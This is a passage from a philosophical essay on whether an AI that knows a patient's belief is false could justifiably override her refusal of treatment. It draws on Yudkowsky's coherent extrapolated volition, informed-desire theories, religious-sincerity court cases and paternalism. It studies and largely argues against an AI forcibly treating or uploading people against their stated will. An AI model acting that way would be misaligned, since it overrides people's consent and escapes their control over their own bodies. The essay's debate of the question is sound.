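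Lord Donaldson's rule in *Re T* protects current desires, since it lets a patient refuse for no reason at all, and it also protects best desires. When the two conflict, judges sometimes prefer the best desire. In *Re MB*, they put the woman's wish for a caesarean ahead of her panic at the needle. If she had cared more about avoiding needles than about having the operation, forcing the operation on her would have been unlawful.

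Coggon suspects that judges also rely on ideal desires without admitting it. In *Re T* the judges doubted that Miss T really held a Witness's values, and they treated blood as a benefit to her. He thinks a judge's sympathy for the patient partly determines which kind of desire the judge follows. Another patient, Ms T, thought her blood was evil. In his view her thinking was no more disordered than that of C, the Broadmoor patient, but the courts upheld only C's refusal.

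An informed desire, or extrapolated preference, resembles a best desire because it starts from the person's own values. But it replaces her beliefs, whereas judges looking for a best desire consider her values and beliefs together, as Mr Justice Poole did when he tried to work out what Mrs W now thought about blood. An informed desire is therefore still her best desire only if her values can be cleanly separated from her beliefs.

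Coggon is also wary of requiring patients to have full knowledge. Nobody has it, and people with power can use that as an excuse to interfere with unusual choices. He points out that nobody expects an atheist to hear and reject the Witnesses' views before consenting to a transfusion. An AI that knew the truth could at least hold the Witness and the atheist to the same standard. If the Witnesses were right about blood, it would have to treat the atheist's consent as the uninformed choice.

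In a later article, *Autonomy, liberty, and medical decision-making*, Coggon and José Miola argued that the courts had failed to separate liberty, a political concept, from autonomy, a moral one. The distinction applies to Miriam, whose mistake about dementia may make her choice less autonomous without reducing her liberty to make it.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces his version of these ideas with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants the diamond that is in one of them and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Someone who wanted to help could advise Fred to change his mind, let him look inside, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond, or let him learn from his mistake. So the example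 alone does not settle whether to correct a person or override him.

Yudkowsky gives four ways of explaining why box A would not help Fred. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would later wish he had chosen box B. He actually wanted the box with the diamond. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

All four explanations fit Fred, but they do not all fit a religious refusal. If there is no God and death is the end, a Witness who dies after refusing blood never finds out that she was wrong, so she is never disappointed and never regrets her choice, although she might have chosen differently if she had known. It is also harder to say which option would have given her what she wanted. She wanted everlasting life, and a transfusion could not have given her that either. It could have given her some more decades, which she also wanted, but less.

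Miriam in version A is much more like Fred. If she refused the treatment and then watched her treated friends stay healthy and clear-headed past a hundred, she would have good reason to regret refusing.

In coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, the AI would make such estimates for everyone. Yudkowsky wants to know what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* reduces the changes to each individual to three: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and greater self-knowledge and self-control. It illustrates the last with someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, but would stop if he saw how bitter he felt toward the people who wear them. Similarly, a Witness might discover that she was refusing blood mostly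 out of fear of being shunned rather than devotion.

In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories*, Yudkowsky describes how an AI might work this out. The AI builds a model that accurately predicts a person's decisions. It separates her ultimate values from her beliefs about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own knowledge, and runs the model again. If she is about to drink bleach that she thinks is water, the revised model predicts that she would choose water.

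The method works in the bleach case because her thirst does not depend on what is in the glass. A Witness's values depend more on her beliefs. She values obeying Jehovah above almost everything, and she could not obey him if he did not exist. The AI could remove that value or replace it with a similar one, such as loyalty to her congregation or reverence for life, and these choices might lead to different conclusions about whether she would accept blood. If the AI chooses according to its own idea of what a sensible person would care about, it is substituting an ideal desire for her best desire.

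Yudkowsky allows that a religious value can outlast the religion. In one of his examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of a hatred that he hides from himself. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Such beings are a myth among Fred's people, but his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger even after he realises this, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Miriam in version C could similarly stop believing that God forbids the treatment but still think that people should accept a natural span of life. She would then be in version E and would still refuse.

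### Distance, muddle and spread

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and expected to replace them with something more principled.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. Her actual decision is at distance zero. She would readily agree with a short-distance wish once someone explained it. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious to her in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. As she is now, she would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible.

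Muddle measures how inconsistent a person's wants are, and spread measures how unpredictable they are. A person's preference about bananas is muddled if he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. If the best possible prediction is a 30 per cent chance that he will want a banana tomorrow, his volition is spread over several answers.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred's volition is muddled because he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. A Witness can be certain without being muddled, since she may be willing to discuss what should happen if she is wrong. If she says that nobody should give her blood even then, because the risk was hers to take, she has given a clear instruction about the possibility the AI is trying to allow for. If she says that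 she would want blood in that case, the AI has something close to conditional permission.

| Case | Likely wish after extrapolation | Distance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fears dementia | Accept | Short, if she trusts the trials | Low |
| B. Misunderstands her church | Accept, if the rule was her only reason | Short | Low |
| C. Thinks God forbids it | No clear answer unless the AI knows whether God does, and what would replace her faith | Medium or long | High |
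| D. Thinks the treated person would not be her | Accept if that person would be her; no clear answer if the question has none | Medium or long | High |
| E. Values a natural lifespan | Refuse | None | Low |
| A Witness who will die without blood | Accept, if no God forbids it | Medium or long | Lower than in C |

The answer is clearer for the Witness than for Miriam in version C, because the Witness came to hospital to be cured. Without the prohibition, she would very probably accept blood. Miriam is healthy, and without her religious objection she might or might not want another eighty years of life.

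The distance also depends on which of the Witness's beliefs the AI corrects. It is short for Ben, who would accept red cells if he heard that his religion now permits them. It is medium for a believer who, after studying the decree in Acts for some years, might come to share Ford's reading of it and accept blood while remaining devout. It is longest for a Witness who finds life without Jehovah unthinkable, and who might not recognise the atheist version of herself.

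If the AI concluded in version D that the question has no answer, it would have to predict how Miriam would react to learning this. Some people would be relieved, and others would be more frightened than before.

In Version E, Miriam has made no error, so extrapolation wouldn't change what she wants if the AI only added knowledge. But Yudkowsky also wants to know what people would think after more reflection, which can change their values. He considers the present arrangement, in which people grow old, sicken and die, the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer. After a century of thought, Miriam might agree with him, or she might be even more certain that he is wrong.

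### Whether CEV would override a refusal

Yudkowsky's text neither supports nor rules out the conclusion that an AI following CEV would treat Miriam by force once it had worked out that she would accept treatment if better informed.

Yudkowsky argues that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reason is that people are too bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. Lord Donaldson could have accepted this limit on human helpers.

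He then exempts AI from this limit. He thinks a genie would not help Fred if it warned him that a wish was dangerous but granted it once he told it to stop arguing. If the wish killed Fred, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between granting it and shooting him. He says humans and genies need different precautions. But the genie can protect Fred by doing nothing, whereas an AI would have to put something into Miriam's body to protect her from her refusal. The passage shows that Yudkowsky did not want an AI to obey every request, but it doesn't show that he wanted an AI to treat people against their will.

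He also wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". If, for example, humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody can now understand, that might not justify filling people's lives with it, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. The AI should take a distant self's warning seriously, but it should need much stronger evidence before following an instruction to do some particular thing.

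If giving Miriam an enhancement counts as a "yes", this rule protects her in most versions. In C and D, the distance and the spread are too great for the AI to act. In A and B, the AI could be confident, but a short distance means that she would readily agree once someone explained, leaving no refusal to override. If she understood the explanation and still refused, the distance was not short.

The result changes if the AI treats Miriam's death as the thing to prevent. The better-informed Miriam is then warning the AI to stop her present self from making a mistake that will shorten her life by decades, and Yudkowsky wanted such warnings to count even when they come from a version of the person far removed from the present one. The same description fits a Witness more naturally, because she will be dead by morning without a transfusion, so the AI could call the transfusion an emergency stop.

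The rule therefore needs a baseline that specifies what happens if the AI does nothing, and whether the AI is responsible for a death that results, but the text doesn't provide one. It does recommend leaving options open where people's future wishes are hard to predict. Waiting does this for Miriam, who can change her mind next year, but not for a Witness who bleeds to death. Read this way, CEV counts more strongly against the kind of refusal that the Illinois court upheld in 1965 than against Miriam's refusal of an enhancement.

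The patient has also said no herself. Her decision is at zero distance, meaning it requires no extrapolation. Yudkowsky gives it some weight, but thinks the horror her future self would predictably feel may outweigh it. If the purpose of listening for "no" is to guard against an AI's mistakes, her refusal is the easiest to detect.

Later in the same document, he reclassified the rule as a feature that people might want in a good future society. He would put it in the AI's starting design only if it did not make the design too hard to improve. He also declined to write individual rights into that design, because he did not trust himself to draft a bill of rights, though he guessed that extrapolated humanity would add one. A right to refuse treatment would therefore have to come from what humanity turned out to want.

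Humanity might well want a right to refuse. CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so Arbital says that the AI should leave matters such as pizza toppings alone. A small group with a strong wish can also outweigh a large group with a weak one. Many people who think Jehovah's Witnesses are mistaken would be appalled to see one held down and transfused, and learning more would not obviously make them care less. On the other hand, Yudkowsky reports that he once ruled out even the smallest "nonconsensual touch" and is no longer sure. He mentions that a good future might shock us because everyone might be uploaded, meaning moved from a brain into a computer, "whether they like it or not". If Miriam refuses enhancement because she fears that the treated person would not be her, uploading would be the most extreme form of the treatment she refused.

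He also imagined the AI setting a few background rules for everyone instead of managing individual lives. His example of an existing rule is that people age and die. An AI that abolished ageing would never need to inject Miriam, but in version E she would still lose the natural lifespan she values unless the AI let her opt out.

#### Atheism and argument

Yudkowsky considers having one person, the Last Judge, review the predicted outcome before the AI acts and either approve or veto it. He imagines Islamist terrorists building such an AI, and says he would not want them to look ahead and discover "that we'll all end up as atheists", because they might then interfere. He presents this only as a possible outcome, and says elsewhere that if some scripture really is the source of all goodness, the extrapolation will show it. He also allows that people might turn out to object to being predicted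 by a machine without an immortal soul, in which case the project should fail harmlessly.

Even if everyone would become an atheist with enough knowledge, an AI could not infer that everyone would want it to treat today's believers by force. Atheist doctors already hold the belief that everyone else would reach, and they respect Jehovah's Witnesses' refusals of treatment.

When asked what happens if someone disagrees with the AI, Yudkowsky replies that a CEV has no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. But he also thinks the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Imaginary gods argue and demand allegiance, he says, but people need a CEV "that will shut up and help". Miriam would be free to go on disagreeing, but if the AI won't explain why it thinks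 she is wrong, it can only honour her refusal or override it. Yudkowsky's reason applies best to versions C and D, since it is hard to see how learning the results of a dementia trial could harm anyone's philosophy.

### Comparing a life with faith and a life without it

The most influential critics of informed-desire accounts doubt that a fully informed person is possible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories*, he starts from the claims that some lives can be judged only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

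Religious lives illustrate both claims. Suppose an adviser has to compare Miriam's life as a believer with her life after losing her faith. If the adviser lives the secular life first, she comes to church already believing that nobody hears her prayers. If she lives the devout life first, she may grieve for her faith during the secular one. The order affects her verdict, and neither order is obviously correct.

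Sobel therefore considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. He thinks this fails too, because remembering a life is different from living it. An adviser who remembers praying, but now knows there was no God, may be unable to say what the prayer was worth. He adds that the sudden return of so many memories might drive her mad.

The order in which someone learns facts can matter as much as the order of her experiences. If a Jehovah's Witness is first told that many scholars read the decree in Acts as a local measure, she may become a Christian who takes blood. If she is first told that there is no God, she may leave in anger, stay because everyone she loves is in the congregation, or conclude that an extra thirty years are not worth having. In each case she ends up knowing the same facts. Sobel makes the related point that a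 person's outlook changes as she ages, so extrapolating from her at 20 and at 60 could produce two advisers who disagree, and it seems arbitrary to pick one.

Yudkowsky's extrapolation also depends on the order of its steps, because he wanted it to include only those parts of a person that she would want included. In version C, Miriam might object to being extrapolated without her faith. If the AI consults her about this before correcting her beliefs, it has to leave her faith in place and will predict a refusal. If it consults her afterwards, the corrected Miriam may be glad that her faith has gone. Yudkowsky places this consultation early, but elsewhere he allows the AI to try a second order of evaluation if the first gives no coherent answer.

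In a 1995 paper, Connie Rosati raises two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and she may not care what her informed self wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would like it. The objection applies strongly to version D, because if Miriam doubts that she would survive a medical treatment, she is unlikely to accept that a being with unlimited knowledge and several lifetimes of memories is her.

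Rosati's second objection is that an adviser who could fully appreciate very different lives would need a character so changeable that she would have no standpoint from which to prefer one. Someone who could fully feel the appeal of both a devout life and a life without devotion might have no basis for choosing between them. Miriam may always have relied on her faith to decide between other things. If the AI removes it, there may be several possible versions of her and no fact about which of them speaks for her.

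Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also thinks her objections would not apply to a more modest theory, in which the adviser knows only everything that the actual person is capable of knowing. Rosati also argues that a person's ideals may conflict with her present motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that the ideals are among those motives. On that view, an adviser who ignored a Witness's hope of becoming more faithful would be ignoring one of the things she wants.

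*Against utilitarianism* collects other replies, which lower the standard. Stephen Campbell argues that a rough ranking of lives is good enough, since people cannot rank ice-cream flavours precisely either. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can judge a life without living it, because she can know the relevant truths about it from outside. His argument seems right for version A, in which Miriam does not need to develop dementia to know that she would hate it. It is less convincing for faith, since believers and former believers often disagree about what faith was like.

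*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* offers a more practical defence. Railton's theory was meant to define a person's good, so it should give an answer in every case, whereas CEV is a method for finding out what people value and can be useful even if it is approximate. Drawing on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the article suggests simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting points and along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain. This avoids having to choose one order of learning, and no version has to remember more than one life.

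A vote would work well for version A, because almost every informed Miriam would accept. For a Witness, the result might depend on which informed versions of the patient the AI includes. If it included only versions who had lost their faith, that choice would decide the result. If sixty out of a hundred fairly chosen versions accepted blood, the vote would mainly measure the spread among them. Yudkowsky says a young AI should not guess when the spread is too large.

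One of Sobel's objections is that an adviser used to a far better existence might think the actual person's life so poor that she would be better off dead, much as someone might judge life after a severe brain injury by comparison with life before it. An adviser who had enjoyed three healthy centuries could dismiss Miriam's eighty years as hardly worth having, merely because the adviser was used to more. In his comment on the article, Yudkowsky attributes this to people's tendency to feel losses roughly twice as strongly as equal gains, and proposes removing that tendency from the model. This would help if the AI could distinguish the tendency from a considered view about how long a life should be.

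Shemmer sets aside Sobel's and Rosati's doubts and asks what a person's informed self could reasonably recommend to her. He imagines that the informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the evidence permits but does not require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. Converting would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view, even if she heard about the recommendation. Shemmer therefore thinks that the informed self should recommend only what it could in principle justify to her or to someone she has good reason to trust.

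Shemmer thinks that with this limit added, Railton's theory no longer matches what most people mean by someone's good, so we have to give up either the theory or the ordinary idea. It seems strange, for example, that Miriam's good should depend on whom she trusts if the treatment would give her a century of happiness and no God objects. Shemmer's condition is more plausible as a limit on what anyone may recommend to her. Her doctor can probably meet it in version A. In version C, an AI that knew the truth about God might be unable to meet it unless someone Miriam already trusted, perhaps her bishop, could follow its reasons.

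## Whether knowing better justifies overriding

Suppose an AI gets past all these difficulties. It knows that Miriam is mistaken, and it has a good estimate of what she would choose if she were not. One could then argue for treating her against her will from four premises:

1. Miriam's refusal depends on a belief.
2. The belief is false, and the AI knows it.
3. Without the belief, she would accept the treatment.
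4. When a person's actual choice conflicts with the one she would make without her false beliefs, the second choice decides.

If all four premises are true, the AI should treat her. The argument doesn't depend on anyone else's values being better than Miriam's, which makes it more attractive than ordinary paternalism. It doesn't apply in version E, where she believes nothing false. In version A, a human doctor could often assert the first three premises with some confidence, and the law would still forbid him to treat her. The law is therefore incompatible with the fourth premise. But the first three are also less certain than they seem.

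### Several reasons, and beliefs too central to remove

Mrs W, the 80-year-old whose advance directive Mr Justice Poole set aside, had signed a form that gave two grounds for refusing blood, her religion and the medical hazards. If either ground would have been enough for her, her refusal did not depend on either belief alone. She would still have refused if she had lost one of them, although she might have accepted blood if she had lost both.

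An AI would therefore have to remove all of a person's false beliefs together and see which reasons were left. Those could include a reason she had never had to rely on. Miriam might fear dementia, think her church forbids the treatment, and also dislike the idea of outliving her husband by sixty years. Only the first two reasons rest on mistakes. She may not know whether the third would be enough by itself, because she has never had to decide on that basis.

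A patient's stated reasons may not help much. People often give the reason they expect the listener to respect, so a Jehovah's Witness tired of arguing about Leviticus might tell a surgeon that she is worried about hepatitis. If the surgeon then proved that the blood was clean, she would still refuse it.

Other beliefs can't be removed without changing much of a person's life. A rough test is how many of her other decisions would change if she lost the belief. If Miriam stopped thinking that the treatment causes dementia, she would take it, and little else about her would change. If a Witness stopped believing in Jehovah, she might leave her congregation, start voting and celebrating birthdays, and question her choice of husband. Her marriage may depend on her religion as much as her refusal does, but nobody thinks an AI could dissolve it for her. The first premise is true of this Witness,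 but it is true of so many of her choices that it can't show she doesn't really mean this one.

### Why courts test sincerity and not truth

Judges in religious cases decline to consider the second premise. The leading American example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a fraud case against a family of faith healers. According to the opinion reprinted in Go Syfert's *United States v. Ballard*, prosecutors listed eighteen claims they said were false, including that a divine being called Saint Germain spoke through Guy Ballard, who had since died, and that Guy, Edna and Donald Ballard had cured hundreds of people. The trial judge let the jurors decide only whether the defendants believed what they said, and the jurors convicted them. An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jurors had not considered whether the claims were true. The Supreme Court held that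 the trial judge had been right to keep that question from the jurors, and sent the case back without clearing the Ballards of fraud.

Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority that "Men may believe what they cannot prove." He reasoned that if jurors could try the Ballards' doctrines, they could also try the miracles of the New Testament. Two justices dissented for opposite reasons, in opinions reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*. Chief Justice Harlan Stone thought some religious claims were open to ordinary proof. If a defendant said he had shaken hands with Saint Germain in San Francisco on a certain day, prosecutors should be free to show that the defendant had never been there. Justice Robert Jackson thought courts should stay out of such cases. He did not see how a jury could separate what a man believes from what is believable, since the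 best evidence that someone is lying is usually that what he described never happened.

Jackson's point is a good one, and it counts against the second premise. Clever and honest people have believed many false things, but an AI that knows a belief is false may assume that the believer half knows it too, and so discount her sincerity. Jackson warned that unbelievers who judge a religious experience are likely not to understand it.

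In *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this restraint to beliefs that the believer has trouble explaining. Eddie Thomas, the Witness who would not make tank turrets, was willing to make sheet steel that might end up in tanks. Indiana's highest court thought this inconsistent and noted that he was "struggling" with his beliefs. The justices replied that religious beliefs need not be "acceptable, logical, consistent, or comprehensible to others" to earn protection. A judge need only determine whether the person acted on an honest conviction. The justices left room to reject a claim too bizarre and too clearly non-religious in motive to deserve protection, but Thomas's was nothing like that.

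Canada's Supreme Court went as far in *Syndicat Northcrest v. Amselem* (2004). Moïse Amselem, an Orthodox Jew, built a succah, a temporary hut for the festival of Succot, on the balcony of his Montreal apartment. The building's rules prohibited constructions on balconies. Its managers offered the Orthodox residents a shared hut in the garden, but they said that each needed his own. The trial judge heard from two rabbis, preferred the one who said that Jews had no such obligation, and ruled against the residents. The Supreme Court reversed his decision by five votes to four. Chan explains in *The Duelling Narratives of Religious Freedom* that the majority limited judges to a minimal inquiry into whether a belief is in good faith, "neither fictitious nor capricious". Three of the dissenters would have required a believer to connect his practice to a text or some other article of faith. The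 fourth gave more weight to the contract the residents had signed.

The majority, whose reasons are reproduced in *Freedom of Religion*, even called it inappropriate to require expert opinions, because the question is what the claimant thinks his obligations are. By that standard, Miriam's mistake about her church in version B would not weaken her legal claim, and her bishop's letter would be irrelevant.

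Chan objects that the majority treated religion as a matter of personal choice and self-fulfilment, whereas many believers think of it as obedience to a law they did not write. This criticism fits Miriam well, because in version B she wants to do what her church actually teaches. A judge who says that her sincere opinion is good enough has missed what she cares about.

### Beliefs that mix fact with religion

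Few real convictions are purely religious. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) considered the case of two families, the Greens and the Hahns, whose companies had to provide health insurance covering contraception. The families objected to covering two kinds of morning-after pill and two kinds of intrauterine device. Their objection combined the biological claim that these methods could stop a fertilised egg from implanting in the womb, a claim about when human life begins, and the claim that paying for the insurance would make them complicit in destroying a life.

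The government accepted that the methods might have that biological effect, but under its regulations, which counted pregnancy from implantation, the result was not an abortion. It disputed the third claim, arguing that the link between buying insurance and destroying an embryo was too remote. The majority refused to rule on that, because it considered the question of when it is wrong to help someone else do wrong to be one of religion and moral philosophy. It asked only whether the families' conviction was honest, which nobody denied.

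Even though the families were sincere, the government could have won under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, a 1993 federal law, by showing that it had a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to pursue it. The majority assumed that the interest was compelling but found that a less restrictive way existed, since insurers could pay for the contraceptives separately. The case also concerned what the families would pay for on behalf of thousands of employees, whereas Miriam's refusal is about her own body.

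Because the government conceded the biology, the justices did not have to decide what would follow if that part of the belief were false. Eight years later, the Food and Drug Administration revised the information for Plan B One-Step, a widely used morning-after pill, to say that it does not prevent implantation. An employer who objected to the pill only because it might prevent implantation would then have had no reason to object, without anyone needing to discuss when life begins.

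A more recent American case, *Detwiler v. Mid-Columbia Medical Center* (2025), concerned a belief of this kind. Go Syfert lists it among the decisions that quote *Ballard*. Sherry Detwiler, who worked for a hospital in Oregon, believed that God required her to keep harmful substances out of her body. She refused nasal swabs for Covid tests because she thought a chemical used to sterilise them caused cancer. A federal appeals court treated her objection to the swabs as a medical judgment rather than a religious belief, and rejected her claim. Whether or not that was fair to her as an employee, the judges divided the belief in the right place, because toxicologists can judge whether a swab is dangerous but not whether God wants her to avoid danger.

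An AI could divide a belief in the same way, and would do it better than most judges. It could tell Detwiler about the swabs without having an opinion about God. But dividing her belief only shows which parts of it the AI can usefully discuss with her. Detwiler lost her claim against the hospital that employed her, but no one would have inferred that the hospital could swab her by force.

### Whether restraint would survive knowledge

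At least four reasons might explain why judges don't rule on religious truth: they don't know it, the state should be neutral between religions, a power to rule on it would be dangerous, and it is none of their business. For human judges, all four support the same conclusion, so there has been little need to separate them. The first reason would not apply to an AI that knew the truth, so we would need to consider it separately from the others.

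Knowing better would remove ignorance as a reason not to override a refusal. Part of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Thomas* depends on ignorance. The justices called the judicial process "singularly ill equipped" to settle disputes within a religion, but a judge who knew what God wanted would be well equipped to settle them.

State neutrality on religion would partly survive. The Centre for Free Expression (2026) distinguishes spiritual matters, such as whether to pray, from civic values, which lawmakers may adopt or reject even when they have religious roots. A state that banned pork would be taking a side about worship, because people outside the religion could see no human good in the ban. Anyone can recognise that keeping people alive is good, so a neutral state can care whether a Witness dies, but it can't announce that Jehovah has no objection to blood. If a judge knew that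 and could prove it to everyone, staying neutral would make as little sense as staying neutral about the shape of the earth. If the judge knew but couldn't prove it, citizens would see only an official enforcing one theology against another, which neutrality is meant to prevent.

The danger of abuse would remain for much the same reason. Douglas worried about jurors in a hostile community, and Jackson about prosecutions degenerating into persecution. A rule that lets those who know the truth override a refusal will also be used by those who only think they know it. The people who control an AI might also change what it treats as true. Miriam could not tell from a hospital bed whether the AI knew the truth, was wrong, or had been altered. The risk would shrink if outsiders could check the AI's knowledge thoroughly, but it is hard to imagine how they would do so in versions C and D.

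The last reason, standing, does not depend on what anyone knows. Douglas wrote that the Constitution makes a man's relation to his God no concern of the state, and he did not make this depend on how much the state knows. Similarly, a bank clerk may know that Miriam's savings would earn more in another account, but still may not move them without her permission. The same applies to her body, with greater force. In *Ballard* and *Thomas* this reason is mixed up with ignorance, but Mrs Malette's battery case shows it clearly.

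### Knowledge and near-certainty

The second premise is that the AI knows better, but in practice it could only assign a very high probability to being right. The difference is unimportant for most beliefs but enormous when the believer thinks that eternal life is at stake, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates.

A Witness will die tonight without blood, and a transfusion would give her 40 more years. Let r be the probability that a forced transfusion would cost her everlasting life. Let L be the number of years she would lose in that case, using some very large number to stand in for eternity. Counting only years, the expected benefit of overriding her is

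(1 − r) × 40 − r × L.

If L is a million years, the two terms balance when r is about 1 in 25,000. An AI that was 99.99 per cent sure she had nothing to lose would still do her more harm than good on average by overriding her, because its remaining doubt of 1 in 10,000 is larger than that. If L is a billion years, the terms balance when r is about 1 in 25 million. If eternity counts as infinite, any value of r above zero makes overriding her infinitely bad.

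These figures depend on what her religion teaches about being forced. Judge Wright thought that Mrs Jones's God would not blame her for a court-imposed transfusion. If the AI were sure of that too, r could be tiny even if God did forbid transfusions. But many believers are much less sure of this than Wright was.

The calculation shares a serious, well-known weakness with Pascal's wager, the claim that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Some other God might punish people who throw away their lives, so either choice could bring an infinite loss and the calculation would give no answer. Anyone could also win any argument by claiming that the stakes were infinite, so hospitals should not make decisions this way.

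It does create a difficulty for people who want to override her for her own sake, because it follows their own method of keeping her values and substituting more accurate beliefs. She cares far more about everlasting life than about 40 years of life. If the AI keeps that value but replaces her certainty with the small probability it still gives her belief, she may well still refuse. To conclude that she would accept, the AI has to be literally certain that her belief is false, ignore very small probabilities, or make her care less about eternity, which would change her values.

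### A predictor that is right 95 per cent of the time

The third premise is a prediction, and it is fairly safe in versions A and B. In C and D, it may depend on the order in which the AI corrects her errors or on which informed version of her it consults. Even where there is a definite answer, the AI can get it wrong, and an AI that advised every hospital would make its mistakes on a large scale.

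In a second illustration, an AI considers a million competent people who are refusing some treatment. It predicts whether each would accept if fully informed, and treats everyone it expects would accept. Its predictions are right 95 per cent of the time, both for those who would accept and for those who would not. It therefore makes 50,000 mistakes, however many of the refusals rest on error. The fewer that do, the more of those mistakes involve forcibly treating people who would have refused even if fully informed.

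| Refusers who would accept if informed | Correctly treated | Treated although they would still refuse | Mistaken share of forced treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 45,000 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |

The lower rows become more realistic once someone has explained the facts. If 450,000 of the 500,000 mistaken people in the first row change their minds when their doctors talk to them, 550,000 people still refuse, and only 50,000 of those would accept if fully informed. The AI would now treat 47,500 of them correctly and 25,000 wrongly. About a third of its forced treatments would be mistakes, because the people it could most easily be right about have already agreed to treatment.

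Someone who cares only about outcomes could accept these numbers. If the treatment is a life-saving transfusion, override in the second row saves 95,000 people and treats 45,000 against even their informed wishes. On that count alone, override would be justified unless wrongly forcing one person is more than about twice as bad as letting one mistaken person die. Accuracy could also improve, and at 99.9 per cent, fewer than 1 in 100 of the forced treatments in the second row would be mistakes. An opponent of override who relied only on error rates would have to concede as AI got better.

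The harder problem is finding out how accurate the AI's predictions are. For beliefs like the one in version A, researchers can test a predictor by informing people and seeing what they choose. They can't do this for version C, because nobody can give believers perfect knowledge about God and see whether they then accept treatment. An accuracy figure for version C, whether 95 or 99.9 per cent, would therefore rest on the AI's performance with other kinds of belief.

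### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's patient

The fourth premise gets much of its appeal from an example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill, who opposed nearly all interference with people for their own good, thought anyone could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty. He wrote that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

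Mill thought that if the bridge is only risky, the man alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, and others should warn him and leave him free to cross. He made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to reflect. Mill allowed force because a warning was impossible, not because the man was wrong. After a warning, the man's own decision stands, and a Witness who has read her doctor's leaflet and signed the refusal form has already been warned.

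The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's idea into soft paternalism, which permits interference with a choice only when the choice is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg rejected the doctrine that preventing people from harming themselves is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. He thought it was a good reason only when their conduct was less than substantially voluntary. He also thought the required degree of voluntariness should rise with the risk and irreversibility of the harm, much as Lord Donaldson later said about capacity.

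A defender of override could argue that Miriam's refusal is perhaps not voluntary enough, because ignorance makes a choice less voluntary and she is ignorant of the truth. Feinberg's "Legal Paternalism" (1971) seems at first to support this argument. He imagines a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor says will harm him. If the patient says that he doesn't care, because the pleasure is worth it, he and the doctor disagree about values, and Feinberg is reluctant to interfere. If the patient says that the drug is harmless, they disagree about a medical fact. Feinberg then lets the state back the doctor, because a man who takes a poison that he thinks is harmless has not really chosen to poison himself.

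On this reasoning, the Miriam who rejects the dementia trials would be making a less than voluntary choice, even after her doctor had explained the trials. But Feinberg's patient wants a drug, and the doctor can withhold it without touching him. Protecting Miriam would mean putting something into her body while she objects. Feinberg compared a person's authority over herself to a nation's sovereignty over its territory, and her body is the least disputable part of that territory. The state can reasonably require more knowledge from someone who wants help doing something dangerous than from someone who wants to be left alone.

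Soft paternalism would also lose its point if every false belief made a choice involuntary, because it was meant to protect people from officials who thought they knew better. If a Witness's theology counts as ignorance, an official can interfere with any choice based on a religion he rejects and call it respect for the believer's true will. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judging a person mistaken by her own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, from judging her mistaken by outside standards. The first, internal kind is still paternalism, and the article suggests that it is probably common in medicine. If an AI treated Miriam because her better-informed self would want treatment, it would be practising internal paternalism, since it would be making the decision for her even though it was acting on her values.

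### When hypothetical consent counts

David Enoch's 2017 paper *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* explains why an imagined choice sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't. It distinguishes two things that people value under the name of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over certain matters, and non-alienation is living a life that fits one's own deepest commitments. What a person would have agreed to can help show whether something fits her commitments, so hypothetical consent can matter for non-alienation. But it cannot give her the final say, because she hasn't actually made the choice.

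Suppose a tap is flooding Miriam's kitchen while she is away, and a neighbour with a key lets himself in to turn it off. He is right to rely on what she would say. If she is standing in the doorway telling him to keep out, he can no longer rely on that, even if he knows she has misunderstood why he came.

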